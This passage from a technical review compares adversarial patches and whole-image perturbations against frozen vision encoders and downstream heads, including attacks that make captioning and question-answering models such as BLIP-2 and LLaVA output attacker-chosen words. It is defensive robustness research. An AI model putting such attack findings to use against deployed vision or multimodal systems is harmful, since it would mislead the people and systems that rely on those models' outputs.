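With ten equally common classes, about a tenth of the images already have the label that the patch produces. Their prediction doesn't change, so they don't count as successes. GTSRB's classes differ in size, so this share depends on which sign's label the patch produces.

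Strong evidence suggests that the patch sends nearly every image to one class, but this is an inference because Zhou and colleagues don't report which labels the attacked images received. On the CIFAR10 task, they tested one patch trained on CIFAR10 images and another trained on ImageNet images. For nine of the fourteen encoders, the two patches had the same success rate to two decimal places. Different patches are unlikely to change exactly the same number of predictions by chance, but they would if both pushed every image into the same class. Zhou and colleagues also report that the attacked images cluster together in feature space, far from the clean ones.

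A pattern can exceed this ceiling by sending images to several different wrong classes, and one perturbation reached 93.6% on a ten-class task. Still, if every image fell into one class on all four tasks, the average success rate would be about 94%, which is close to what the patch achieved on every ImageNet encoder. The small differences between those encoders are therefore weak evidence of how robust each is to patches, and a claim of "over 90%" depends partly on how many classes the tasks have.

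On the ImageNet subset, the clean classifiers were right on only 38% to 57% of images, so many successful attacks replaced one wrong answer with another.

### Retrieval

Zhou and colleagues measured retrieval on six encoders, using mean average precision over the first ten results. On STL10, the whole-image perturbation lowered the average across encoders from 75% to 22.9%, and the patch lowered it to 23.1%. On GTSRB, the perturbation lowered it from 87% to 40%, and the patch lowered it to 11%.

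On STL10, the first result was correct for only about one query in ten under both attacks. Guessing among ten classes would do as well, so neither attack could lower accuracy much further, and the tie doesn't show that they were equally strong. GTSRB is more informative because the perturbation left the first result correct for 27% to 41% of queries, compared with 7% to 10% under the patch. For four of the six encoders, the patch figure was exactly 10.00%, which again looks like a collapse, with every query returning the same sign.

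Even this advantage depends on the encoder. The main text attributes the figures to encoders trained on CIFAR10, but those figures match the appendix's results for ImageNet encoders. On the CIFAR10 encoders, the patch damaged GTSRB retrieval more than the perturbation did for three methods and less for the other three. The split was the same whichever images the attacker trained on.

### Are downstream tasks more vulnerable to patches?

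Zhou and colleagues conclude that they are, but their main comparison doesn't establish this as a general rule, because the two budgets were unequal.

A secondary experiment by Zhou and colleagues supports the claim better. They varied the patch's area between 0.5% and 5% on six ImageNet encoders, with CIFAR10 as the task, and success apparently stayed at roughly 80% or more even for the smallest patch. If that patch changed each value by half the brightness range, its L2 size equalled that of a whole-image change of 9/255, and its L1 size that of only 0.6/255. The whole-image perturbation at 10/255 succeeded on 70% to 88% of images for the same encoders, with an average of 78%. Under that assumption, the patch was no larger in either norm and did about as well or slightly better. This is good evidence that concentrating a universal attack in a small area can be efficient against these small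 networks.

However, the result depends on the attack method as well as on whether the attack is a patch or a whole-image perturbation. In a separate test on STL10, an older way of optimising a universal patch succeeded on an average of 53% of images, compared with 56% for AdvEncoder's perturbation and 88% for its patch. If the older patch had been the only one tested, patches would have appeared slightly weaker than perturbations.

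Patches may be easier to find than whole-image perturbations. They worked well with anywhere from 100 to 50,000 training pictures, whereas the perturbation generally improved with more pictures. It is hard to find one faint pattern that moves thousands of different images across a decision boundary, and the perturbation's lower scores may partly reflect a failure to optimise it fully.

### Noise, fine-tuning and adversarial training

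Zhou and colleagues also tested ordinary defences against the two attacks. Adding random noise to the input barely affected the patch, and a noise level of 0.03 (about 8 brightness steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1) weakened the perturbation only slightly. Stronger noise was not a useful defence because it significantly reduced the classifier's accuracy on clean images.

The researchers also fine-tuned the whole encoder on ten classes from each downstream dataset. Both attacks still worked, and the patch apparently succeeded on roughly 80% or more of images in every case. This shows that these patterns can still work after every weight changes, but the paper doesn't report how much the weights changed, and ten classes is a small number. Removing between 10% and 70% of the network's weights didn't stop the attacks either.

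Adversarial training teaches an encoder to resist attacks by training it on attacked images. The paper applies it to a SimCLR encoder with ImageNet pictures and uses CIFAR10 as the downstream task. The paper reports that this training "slightly affects" the perturbation and doesn't affect the patch. But the defender makes a real gain, because the perturbation regained its success only at a higher strength limit, in a test that went up to ε = 0.12, about three times the original budget. The patch result may not be surprising, because training against faint changes everywhere gives an encoder no examples of a strong change in one place. A patch at the one-class ceiling could also lose some of its effect on the features without any drop in its success rate.

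The paper also reports successful attacks on five CLIP encoders, some of them vision transformers, and on a fine-tuned object detection and segmentation system. In its tests, perturbations made for one ResNet18 often worked on another trained on the same data by a different method. On GTSRB, the success rates of these transferred perturbations ranged from 52% to 74%, not far from their rates on the encoders they were made for.

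### Seven filled squares or 50,000 scattered pixels

*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) compares concentrated and scattered changes on a vision transformer. It attacks BLIP, a captioning model, and tries to make it include a word of the attacker's choice in the caption for any image, which is much harder than causing an error of any kind. The attack adapts *Patch-Fool* by choosing the squares and optimising one pattern over a small set of photographs to produce the target caption. Parekh tested it on 50 unseen photographs for each target word.

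BLIP divides a 384 × 384 image into 576 squares and adds a class token, which gives 577 tokens. The concentrated version of the attack alters three, five or seven whole squares. The scattered version alters 30,000 to 50,000 pixels anywhere in the image. Parekh tested both versions with six target words, and the table gives the averages over those words.

| Whole squares altered | Share of the image | Success (%) | Scattered pixels altered | Share of the image | Success (%) |
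|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5% | 62 | 30,000 | 20% | 62 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 84 | 40,000 | 27% | 85 |
| 7 | 1.2% | 94 | 50,000 | 34% | 95 |

The rows match almost perfectly, but the scattered attack needed about 28 to 39 times as many pixels. Fu and colleagues found only a small disadvantage to scattering on the transformer DeiT-S, where the attacker made a separate change for each image and any error counted as a success.

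Both versions used the same model, target words and learning rate, but differed in the number of optimisation steps, the number of photographs per step and the weight on the attention objective. More importantly, Parekh doesn't state a strength limit for either version, so the L1 and L2 sizes are unknown.

If both versions had the same strength limit, the scattered attack could have chosen the same pixels as the seven squares, so its best solution must be at least as good as the concentrated attack's. The result therefore shows that the method found concentrated solutions much more easily, probably because controlling a whole square gives the attacker control of the whole token. It doesn't show that scattered changes need 28 times as many pixels.

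### Equal strength, a tenth of the area

The robot-model study by Zhang and colleagues compared two attacks with the same ε, step size and number of steps. The plain version can change every square of the image, while the sparse variant changes only the 10% of squares that receive the most attention from the encoder. The table shows how often OpenVLA failed its tasks.

| ε | PGD steps | Whole image (%) | Top 10% of squares (%) |
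|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2 | 39.2 | 39.1 |
| 4/255 | 4 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| 8/255 | 8 | 100 | 100 |

The sparse attack did as much damage as the whole-image attack, although its maximum L1 size was only a tenth as large. Taken at face value, this is the strongest result in favour of concentrating the perturbation, since perturbing the other 90% of the image did no further damage.

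This close agreement is surprising because the failure rate at 2/255 was well below its maximum. Doubling ε raised it by more than 50 points, but a tenfold increase in area made no visible difference. Each figure comes from about 2,000 attempts, so chance could hide a gap of only about three points. The attention maps in the paper offer one explanation, because the encoder attended mainly to the robot arm and the background may have mattered little. Another possibility is that the attack was less sparse than described. The printed algorithm first adds random noise to the whole image and restricts only the later updates to the chosen squares, so more than 10% of the image may have changed. Random noise alone did almost no damage, however, so it can't explain the sparse attack's success.

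Zhang and colleagues also tested a conventional patch with no strength limit. It made every task fail, and this 100% failure rate can't be used to rank it against their own attacks. The patch took about 15 hours to compute for one suite of tasks, but it then works unchanged on every frame. Each step of the faint attack took 0.06 seconds, but the attack has to be computed again for each frame.

### The claim that patches are harder to see

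Ai and colleagues argue that patches are less visible than whole-image noise under the same budget, meaning the same ε. If ε limited the change from the original pixels, the noise could be twelve times as large as the patches in L1 norm and 3.5 times as large in L2 norm, so it should be easier to see.

Ai and colleagues also compared the attacks at roughly equal effectiveness, which is a better test. Whole-image noise needed ε = 64/255 to perform about as well as the patches, which visibly degraded the images. They judged visibility from example pictures and report no human ratings. Their attacker also lacked the encoder's gradients. An attacker with those gradients could find much fainter noise that works, so the patches' visibility advantage may not apply to public encoders.

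Their control for occlusion is more convincing, and it shows that the patches did more than hide part of the picture. Blacking out the chosen cells left BLIP-2's answers with a similarity of only 0.46 to the target text, about the same as for unaltered images. Optimising the cells' contents raised the similarity to 0.84.

### Equal total change, distributed differently

Shirian and Vadaei come closest to a matched test, because they gave every attack the same L1 budget, caps and images. The standard attacks spread their changes almost evenly, with 10.6% to 11.3% of the total change in the tenth of the image with the largest gradients. Their guided attack, which was more successful, put 19% to 30% there.

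Spreading the perturbation unevenly produced part of the gain, and directing it to sensitive places added more. This supports the idea that moderate concentration helps an attack at equal L1 size. But the caps ruled out a true patch and the attacked models were robust classifiers, so the result can't show how a strong patch would compare on an ordinary pre-trained encoder.

Tae and Lee placed a small patch on the gripper of a robot controlled by the policy π0 and set a limit, ε, on how far the patch could change from its starting pattern. The attack succeeded on at most 8.2% of tasks for ε up to 0.05, but on 97% at ε = 0.1. A greyscale patch needed about twice the ε of a coloured one. In a separate test against a different policy, π0.5, doubling the patch's width from 32 to 64 pixels raised the success rate from 0.4% to only 8.9%. The first test varied perturbation strength at a fixed area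 and the second varied area at a fixed strength, on different policies, so the results can't be combined to show how success depends on both.

### A grid of strength and area

A decisive experiment would test one frozen encoder on a grid of areas and values of ε, the limit on the change from the original pixels. A standard whole-image attack would be the cell with 100% of the area and a small ε, and an unrestricted patch would be a cell with a small area and the largest possible ε. AdvEncoder's main comparison covers only two distant cells of this grid.

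The most useful cells have equal total change. The table starts from a whole-image attack at 2/255 on a 224 × 224 image and is calculated as if every value inside the attacked region changed by the full limit.

| Side of the region (pixels) | Share of the image | ε for equal L1 size | ε for equal L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 100% | 2/255 | 2/255 |
| 112 | 25% | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| 56 | 6.3% | 32/255 | 8/255 |
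| 28 | 1.6% | 128/255 | 16/255 |

In the simple linear model, attacks of equal L1 size do equal damage. If attack success rose down the third column, concentrating the change would help even when its total size stayed the same, whereas a fall would favor spreading it out. Success could also peak at a middle region size. Fu and colleagues found that four faint squares beat one stronger square of equal L1 size, which suggests that the smallest region isn't always best. Large changes sometimes push pixels to the limit of black or white, so the experimenter should report the L1 and L2 sizes of the change actually applied.

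If each region lies inside the next larger one, the true attack success rate can't fall as area or ε grows, so any measured fall means the optimiser missed a successful attack. Starting each attack from the best solution in the neighbouring smaller cell would prevent such falls. The attacks in every cell should also use the same loss and run until more steps no longer help.

The downstream task should have many classes, and the results should include the share of images given the most common wrong label, which would reveal a collapse into one class. Most cells should use budgets at which neither attack succeeds on nearly every image.

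The effect of position needs to be measured separately, because an attacker can choose where to place a perturbed region but has no such choice in a whole-image attack. The experimenter could repeat the grid with regions at random positions and at the most sensitive position. A harmless patch of each size would measure the effect of covering part of the image. Universal and per-image attacks also need separate grids.

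Testing the claim about visibility would require people to judge images from the same cells. A comparison at equal visibility might favour a different shape from a comparison at equal L1 size. Matching visibility would also be closer to the attacker's problem when someone is looking at the image.

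## Why downstream tasks respond differently

Most of the comparisons so far scored a classifier, which gives one answer per image. Other heads can respond very differently to the same attack on the same encoder. Three features of a task help to explain why:

- the vectors its head reads, which may be the class token, the image tokens or both
- how far the task depends on relations between places, such as where an object ends or which of two walls is nearer
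- how its score combines many outputs, for example by averaging over pixels

These causes overlap. Segmentation heads take image tokens as input, their task requires spatial information, and their score depends on every pixel, so segmentation results alone can't show which of the three causes mattered.

### How scores count local damage

Suppose a patch covers 3% of a 224 × 224 image, which makes it about 39 pixels wide. If it changes a classifier's prediction, the whole image counts as wrong. A segmentation head labels each of the 50,176 pixels, so if the patch affects only the area it covers, it can spoil at most about 3% of the labels. A head that labelled 90% of the pixels correctly without the patch would still label at least about 87% correctly with it.

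The effect rarely stops at the patch's edge. If it extended 20 pixels beyond it on every side, the affected area would be 79 pixels wide and cover 12.4% of the image, or 6.9% if the patch were in a corner.

Some scores also give local damage more weight than a plain count of pixels does. The mIoU treats all classes equally, however small they are. Take an image with 9,700 pixels of road and 300 of a traffic sign, and a patch that makes the head label the sign as road. The head still labels 97% of the pixels correctly, but the IoU is 97% for road and zero for the sign, so the mIoU falls from 100% to 48.5%. (Benchmarks usually add up pixels over a whole dataset, so the drop is this large only if a patch hides the sign in every image.)

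RMSE also magnifies local damage. If the error is 0.5 metres everywhere and a patch raises it to 5 metres on 3% of the pixels, RMSE doubles to 1.0, while the average absolute error rises only to about 0.64. Dense tasks therefore dilute the effect of a patch on pixel accuracy, but much less on the scores that most studies report.

### The same whole-image attack on three tasks

A whole-image perturbation can disturb every token, so this kind of dilution doesn't limit it. In 2024, Kowalczuk and colleagues attacked classification, segmentation and depth estimation on the same frozen encoders at ε = 8/255.

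The table gives their results for the smallest DINOv2, ViT-S/14. Its last column applies the relative efficiency of Pulfer and colleagues to the feature attack:

η = 100 × (score under feature attack − clean score) / (score under task-specific attack − clean score)

| Dataset | Measure | Clean | Feature attack | Task-specific attack | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 99% |
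| CIFAR100 | Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| STL10 | Accuracy | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 94% |
| ADE20k | mIoU | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |
| CityScapes | mIoU | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 98% |
| PASCAL VOC | mIoU | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 101% |
| NYU Depth | RMSE | 0.49 | 1.54 | 2.60 | 50% |

Classification and segmentation performance both fell almost to zero, so these figures can't show which task is more fragile. Accuracy on CIFAR10 ended well below the 10% expected from guessing because the attack pushes each image away from its own class.

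Depth is the exception, as the feature attack tripled the error but did only half as much damage as the task-specific attack, and 36% as much on the larger ViT-B/14. This is partly due to scoring, since a depth error can keep growing, while moving the embedding further does no more harm once a label is wrong. The direction of the shift probably matters too, because a long shift in almost any direction can change a class label, but only some directions change a depth estimate.

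Depth error can also exceed the task-specific figure of 2.60. The attack by Belousov and colleagues on a small DINOv2 reached 6.41 metres with a perturbation limit of only 3/255, although the heads and attack settings differed. The loss that Kowalczuk and colleagues used may have weakened their attack. One of its terms compares depth changes between neighbouring pixels, and the other gives much less weight to errors shared across the whole image. In the usual form of that second term, multiplying every predicted distance by the same factor counts only 39% as much as an equally large logarithmic error that varies between pixels and averages to zero. RMSE does not discount shared errors in this way, so an attack that directly maximises RMSE might do more damage.

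Attacks on segmentation have a different problem because the loss is averaged over pixels. An ordinary loss keeps growing as the head becomes more confident in labels that are already wrong, which doesn't lower the mIoU. SegPGD, the task-specific attack in the table, first counts only the pixels that the head still labels correctly. It then gradually raises the weight of the mislabeled pixels until both groups count about equally, presumably to keep the mislabeled ones from flipping back.

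### Why resistance to a feature attack didn't protect the head

Kowalczuk and colleagues also tested DeACL, a method from 2022 that fine-tunes an encoder to resist feature attacks. It trains a copy f_R of the original encoder f to minimise

d(f_R(x), f(x)) + 2 · d(f_R(x_adv), f_R(x))

where d measures how different two embeddings are, using cosine similarity. The left-hand term keeps the embeddings of clean images close to the original ones, and the other keeps an attacked image's embedding close to that of the clean image. The method needs no labels and no head. The researchers applied it to an older DINO encoder, ViT-B/16, using ImageNet pictures and perturbations of up to 4/255, and then attacked the result at 8/255.

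| Dataset | Encoder | Clean | Feature attack | Task-specific attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (accuracy) | Standard | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| | DeACL | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| STL10 (accuracy) | Standard | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | DeACL | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| ADE20k (mIoU) | Standard | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | DeACL | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| CityScapes (mIoU) | Standard | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
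| | DeACL | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| NYU Depth (RMSE) | Standard | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.79 |
| | DeACL | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.71 |

On CIFAR10, the fine-tuned encoder looks fairly robust to the feature attack but fails under the other attack with the same budget. Perturbations that defeat the classifier therefore exist within that budget, but the feature attack didn't find them. DeACL reduces how far a feature attack can shift the encoder's features, but even a small shift can change the prediction if it is toward the nearest decision boundary. DeACL also trains the encoder against almost the same loss that the feature attack uses, so testing with this attack overstates the encoder's robustness.

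Kowalczuk and colleagues offer the change of dataset as another explanation. DeACL's original tests used CIFAR-10 throughout, while theirs fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on other datasets. Accuracy under the task-specific attack clearly improved only on STL10, whose images come from ImageNet. This fits Nern and colleagues' finding that perturbations moved an ImageNet encoder's features about twelve times as far on enlarged CIFAR-10 images as on ImageNet images. But accuracy on STL10 was still only 0.23, so the change of dataset can't be the whole explanation. The test attack was also twice as strong as the one used in training, which may have contributed.

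The 0.73 may not be meaningful even if the attacker has no access to the head, because an attacker who knows the task could train a linear head on similar public images and attack through that instead. Since the encoder is frozen and the heads are simple, the substitute might well resemble the real head closely enough for the attack to work.

The drop in performance on clean images after DeACL also varied by task. Relative to the original values, accuracy on CIFAR10 fell by about 3%, mIoU fell by 11% on ADE20k and 20% on CityScapes, and the depth error rose by 11%. The losses may be larger on dense tasks because the fine-tuning mainly preserved a summary of the whole image, which would let the image tokens drift further from their original values, but the experiment doesn't test this.

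### Attacks on the class token and on image tokens

Pulfer and colleagues compared attacks on different tokens of the small DINOv2 model at a fixed distortion of 40 dB. The table shows the classifier's accuracy and the mIoU of a segmentation head on PASCAL VOC.

| Target of the attack | Classification (%) | Segmentation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Class token | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Image tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 |
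| Both kinds of token | 2.0 | 13.3 |
| Classification head | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Segmentation head | 40.6 | 9.2 |

The attack on the image tokens did more damage to both tasks than the attack on the class token, although a classifier that depended only on the class token should be hurt most by an attack on that token. One likely reason is that the class token collects its information from the image tokens, layer by layer. When the researchers attacked the image tokens at the eighth of the twelve layers, accuracy fell to 9.8%. Attacking the class token at the same layer left accuracy at 64.1%, perhaps because the class token could still gather intact information in the remaining four layers.

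This doesn't explain everything, though. At the last layer, attacking the class token turned that token much further from its original direction than attacking the image tokens did (cosine similarity of −0.8 compared with −0.3), yet accuracy was higher (7.5% compared with 0.1%). This may be because the classification head also uses the image tokens. In another analysis, Pulfer and colleagues build each image's feature vector by joining the class token to the average of the image tokens, and a head trained on such vectors would be vulnerable to both attacks.

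Attacks through the heads also transfer unequally between tasks. An attack through the classification head ruined segmentation, but the classifier still labeled 40.6% of images correctly after an attack through the segmentation head. The medium-sized DINOv2 showed the same pattern. A segmentation attack can change the labels of many separate places without changing the image summary much, while an attack that changes the summary usually has to disturb many places.

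Some of the example pictures show another reason why classification attacks do so well against segmentation. The outlines of objects stay almost the same and only the label changes, for instance from one animal to another. A bird with a perfect outline but the label "dog" contributes nothing to the bird class's IoU, so a low mIoU doesn't prove that the encoder has lost information about where objects are. The examples are few, but scoring the outlines separately, ignoring class, could show how common this is.

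Small differences in relative efficiency shouldn't carry much weight. On the medium DINOv2, the image-token attack reached 102% on segmentation, so the task-specific attack used as the reference was not the worst case. For the small model, a second table in the paper gives an mIoU of 11.8 rather than 9.2 for the segmentation attack, apparently under the same conditions. Using 11.8 would raise the relative efficiency of the image-token attack from 97% to 100%.

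### Do dense tasks depend more on attention?

Disrupting a transformer's attention might especially harm tasks that depend on spatial relations. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) tests this by comparing two attack losses. The embedding attack is an ordinary feature attack. The attention attack multiplies each of the last layer's attention weights between image tokens by its value on the clean image, then minimises the sum. Tokens that received a lot of attention on the clean image then receive little, and the attention moves to other tokens.

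| Task and measure | ε | Clean | Embedding attack | Attention attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, attack success (%) | 2/255 | – | 97.9 | 86.4 | embedding |
| Text retrieval, correct caption missing from top ten (%) | 2/255 | – | 97.4 | 74.8 | embedding |
| Captioning with BLIP-2, CIDEr | 8/255 | 1.29 | 0.19 | 0.08 | attention |
| Segmentation, ViT-B/14, mIoU | 8/255 | 0.45 | 0.044 | 0.010 | attention |
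| Depth, ViT-B/14, RMSE | 8/255 | 0.46 | 1.07 | 1.35 | attention |
| Depth, ViT-S/14, RMSE | 8/255 | 0.49 | 1.44 | 1.50 | attention |

Silva and colleagues conclude that classification and retrieval depend mostly on the image's overall representation, while captioning, segmentation and depth depend on spatial relations. The pattern is consistent, but the gap is narrow for the small depth model. For most of these tasks, combining the two attacks worked about as well as using the better one alone, so an attacker who doesn't know the task loses little by combining them.

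The feature attack by Kowalczuk and colleagues weakens the spatial explanation, because it did not target attention but performed about as well as the attention attack on the same encoders at the same ε. It raised the depth error to 1.54 on ViT-S/14, slightly above the attention attack's result, and to 1.29 on ViT-B/14, slightly below it. On ADE20k, it lowered the mIoU to 0.01 and 0.00, respectively.

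That attack targeted the image tokens. The attention loss also covers every pair of image tokens but leaves out the class token, whereas Silva and colleagues describe their embedding only as the output of a layer. If the class token strongly influenced that output, the difference between tasks could come from the choice of tokens and have little to do with spatial relations. A cleaner test would compare the attention attack with an embedding attack on image tokens alone, using the same optimiser and number of steps.

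### Captions, questions and what is left for language

Vision-language models add a language model that can partly make up for damaged features. In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) computed attacks on a public CLIP encoder and applied them to more than 20 systems for segmentation, object detection, captioning and question answering. Their attack, PRM, uses ε = 8/255 and reduces the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked versions of each token separately, in every layer. Treating tokens separately spreads the damage over the whole image, which helps an attacker who doesn't know which regions a task depends on.

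PRM damaged dense tasks the most and question answering the least. With the better of two CLIP encoders for each system, the object detectors kept an average of 29% of their score on classes from their training data and 14% on new classes, where detection relies more on what CLIP learned. The question-answering models kept 67%.

These averages mix the effect of the task with that of the encoder. Many of the segmentation and detection systems use ViT-B/16, the architecture that the attacker used in one of the two versions, but neither question-answering model does. Comparing only systems built on the larger ViT-L encoders removes some of the advantage the attacker gets from this match. The table shows how much of the clean score remained when the attacker used ViT-B/16.

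| System (all with ViT-L) | Task | Score left |
|---|---|---|
| MasQCLIP | Segmentation | 22% |
| SAN | Segmentation | 25% |
| CAT-Seg | Segmentation | 35% |
| OpenFlamingo | Captioning (CIDEr) | 52% |
| LLaVA | Captioning (CIDEr) | 53% |
| OpenFlamingo | Question answering | 65% |
| LLaVA | Question answering | 70% |

The order of the tasks stays the same across encoders, so the choice of encoder doesn't fully explain the differences between them. Hu and colleagues suggest that question-answering models learn to guess from the wording of the question, which makes them less dependent on the image.

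How robust a task looks also depends on the score used. Under attack, LLaVA's captions kept 53% of their CIDEr score, which gives more weight to rare, informative words. They kept 79% of their BLEU-1 score, which counts single matching words, including common ones such as "a" and "on". By BLEU-1, captioning would look more robust than question answering.

Pulfer and colleagues found that attacks on PaliGemma's encoder lowered accuracy more on open questions than on yes/no questions, and the raw figures show the same. But the yes/no figures include points that could be earned by guessing, which can hide much of an attack's effect. The table compares raw accuracy with the share of the clean score that remains after subtracting the 50% for guessing from both the clean and attacked yes/no figures.

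| Distortion | Yes/no (%) | Counting (%) | Other (%) | Yes/no left above guessing | Counting left | Other left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9 | 72.5 | 76.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 45 dB | 83.4 | 50.6 | 53.4 | 73% | 70% | 69% |
| 40 dB | 76.0 | 38.7 | 41.6 | 57% | 53% | 54% |
| 35 dB | 67.5 | 25.6 | 28.5 | 38% | 35% | 37% |

After the correction, the three kinds of question lose nearly the same share at every level. Guessing also earns some points on counting and other questions, so this similarity may be partly coincidence. Still, the apparent robustness of yes/no questions seems to come mostly from the scoring.

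### One perturbation for two tasks

An attack that severely degrades performance on one task can leave another almost unaffected. In *Bridging the Task Gap*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied the original CLIP and DenseCLIP, a version fine-tuned for object detection. Both models used a ResNet-50 encoder, and the total perturbation limit was 8/255. They measured detection by mean average precision and retrieval by the share of images for which the top-ranked text was correct.

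| Attack computed on | Detection with DenseCLIP | Retrieval with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 24.0 | 46.24 |
| CLIP | 20.3 | 0.1 |
| DenseCLIP | 0.0 | 42.08 |
| Both at once | 0.0 | 39.1 |
| DenseCLIP at 6/255, then CLIP at 2/255 | 5.1 | 0.24 |

The attack on CLIP lowered its retrieval score by 99.8% but DenseCLIP's detection score by only 15.8%. The attack on DenseCLIP lowered its detection score by 100% but CLIP's retrieval score by only 9.0%. This seems inconsistent with the paper's claim that perturbations made for fine-grained tasks often transfer better. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure of the combined attack to conflicting gradients, with the detection gradient usually dominating.

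The conflict between detection and retrieval can't be fundamental, because the two-stage attack found perturbations within the same total limit that badly damaged both. The combined attack failed on retrieval because its optimisation didn't find such perturbations. How badly the two-stage attack damaged detection is uncertain, as the loss is 78.8% in one table and 89.8% in another for what seems to be the same setting.

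More importantly, the experiment changed the model's weights as well as its task, because DenseCLIP has been fine-tuned. In the experiment by Pulfer and colleagues, the two heads shared one frozen encoder, and the segmentation attack did 58% as much damage to classification as an attack made for classification. The models and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the result suggests that altered weights, and not only a conflict between tasks, kept the CLIP attacks from transferring.

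### Patches and segmentation far from the patch

The 3% calculation assumed that a patch's effect stays local, but attention can spread it across the image. In *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put a 150 × 150 patch in the bottom right corner of ADE20K images to make the model output a map of the attacker's choice for the entire image. In the "Permute" test, the target map replaced each correct label with one that didn't appear in the image. In the "Strip" test, the target map consisted of stripes with random labels. The table gives the mIoU between the model's output and the attacker's map, so a higher figure means a more successful attack.

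| Encoder | Attention | Permute (%) | Strip (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | none | 5.86 | 4.67 |
| ResNet-101 | none | 7.01 | 7.05 |
| PoolFormer | none | 9.57 | 9.47 |
| Swin | local | 20.81 | 16.52 |
| ResNet-50 with an added attention layer | global | 40.42 | 38.66 |
| ViT | global | 74.57 | 64.21 |
| DeiT | global | 79.16 | 85.11 |

ConvNeXt, Swin and DeiT are the fairest comparison because they used the same type of segmentation head. In the Permute test, the attack scored about 6% on ConvNeXt, which has no attention, 21% on Swin, which has local attention, and 79% on DeiT, which has global attention. Two other results help to separate the effect of attention from that of the rest of the architecture. PoolFormer, which has the layout of a transformer but replaces attention with pooling, resisted the attack well. Adding global attention to a convolutional ResNet-50 made it much easier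 to control from the corner.

A low figure means only that the patch couldn't make the model predict the chosen map far from the patch. Making distant labels wrong in some other way is easier, and the patch might have done that even in the convolutional models.

Other studies link distant effects to a model's field of view. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared convolutional networks such as PIDNet with the transformer SegFormer and found that the damage stayed local only in the convolutional models. Concern about distant effects predates the use of transformers in segmentation. *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) describes earlier attacks in which a patch elsewhere in the scene created "dead zones" for one class of object, and models with a larger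 field of view were more sensitive to them. Yuan and colleagues also describe IPatch, an attack designed to change the labels of areas far from the patch.

A convolutional encoder does not guarantee protection against patches. *OmniPatch* (2026) presents a universal patch that works on both transformer and convolutional segmentation models. Even local damage can be serious if the patch is on an important object, such as a road sign.

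Object detection is vulnerable because a detector gives an output for each object, so a patch on a person only has to affect the features of that person. *InfraPatch* describes earlier work in which printable patches hid people from detectors in surveillance images, and a T-shirt pattern did so while the wearer moved. If a detector misses one person in a crowd, its average score may barely fall, even though hiding that person may be all the attacker wanted.

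Pulfer and colleagues cite a 2020 patch attack on depth estimation, but none of the studies cited here measures how a patch affects a depth head on a frozen, general-purpose encoder. Because RMSE squares each pixel's error before averaging, a small patch could produce a noticeable error even if its effect stayed local.

### The same patch areas on classification, captions and questions

*InfraPatch* (Hu et al.) varied patch area on three tasks. It optimised a grey patch separately for each image, with full access to the model and always with a giraffe as the target. The table shows the success rate at each area.

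| Model | What counts as success | 3% | 5% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | "Giraffe" wins with a margin above 0.02 | 92.7% | 95.2% | 97.0% |
| BLIP-2 | The caption mentions a giraffe | 76.7% | 86.0% | 89.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | The answer to "Is there a giraffe?" changes from no to yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Patches of the same size without optimised contents never produced the target, so covering part of the picture can't explain these results. Area mattered most for captioning, where the success rate rose by 13 points as the patch grew from 3% to 7% of the image. For CLIP, the rise was 7 more images out of 165. LLaVA was already at its maximum with the smallest patch, so the effect of area on it is unknown.

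Each row of the table uses a different model and a different definition of success, so the table does not rank the tasks. Changing one word from "no" to "yes", for example, is probably easier than getting a new animal into a freely written caption. Success rates also varied about as much between models on the same task as between tasks. With a 5% patch, they ranged from 91% to 100% across four classifiers and from 86% to 96% across three captioning models. All of the models were fine-tuned with LoRA for infrared images, and the test images were synthetic, so the rates may not carry over to ordinary photographs.

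Choosing a better position for the patch helped about as much as making it larger. Searching for a good position instead of using a random one raised the success rate by 10.3 points on BLIP-2 and 6.7 on CLIP, though the search also allowed slightly more optimisation steps. Enlarging the patch from 3% to 5% raised the success rate by 9.3 points on BLIP-2 and 2.4 on CLIP.

Question answering was the hardest task to damage with PRM but the easiest with the patch attack. PRM used a public encoder to cause errors of any kind, while the patch attack used gradients from the entire model to make it output one particular word. Claims about how robust question answering is should therefore specify what the attacker knows and is trying to do.

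### Separating the task from the type of attack

Yuan and colleagues found that local attention was more robust than global attention against patch attacks on segmentation. This apparently contradicts an earlier study by Mao and colleagues, in which Swin's local attention made classifiers less robust than ViT's global attention under whole-image perturbations. Yuan and colleagues attribute the reversal to the combination of attack and task. When noise covers the whole image, global attention lets a classifier use evidence from other regions if the most important one is damaged. When a patch attacks a segmentation model, global attention spreads the damage to pixels that would otherwise be unaffected.

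The experiments by Gu, Tresp and Qin help to separate the effect of the attack type from that of the task, because they tested patches on classification. Swin was more robust than DeiT there too. Local attention was therefore safer against patches in both tasks, which suggests that the type of attack explains the reversal better than the task does. Testing a whole-image attack on segmentation with both kinds of attention would complete the comparison.

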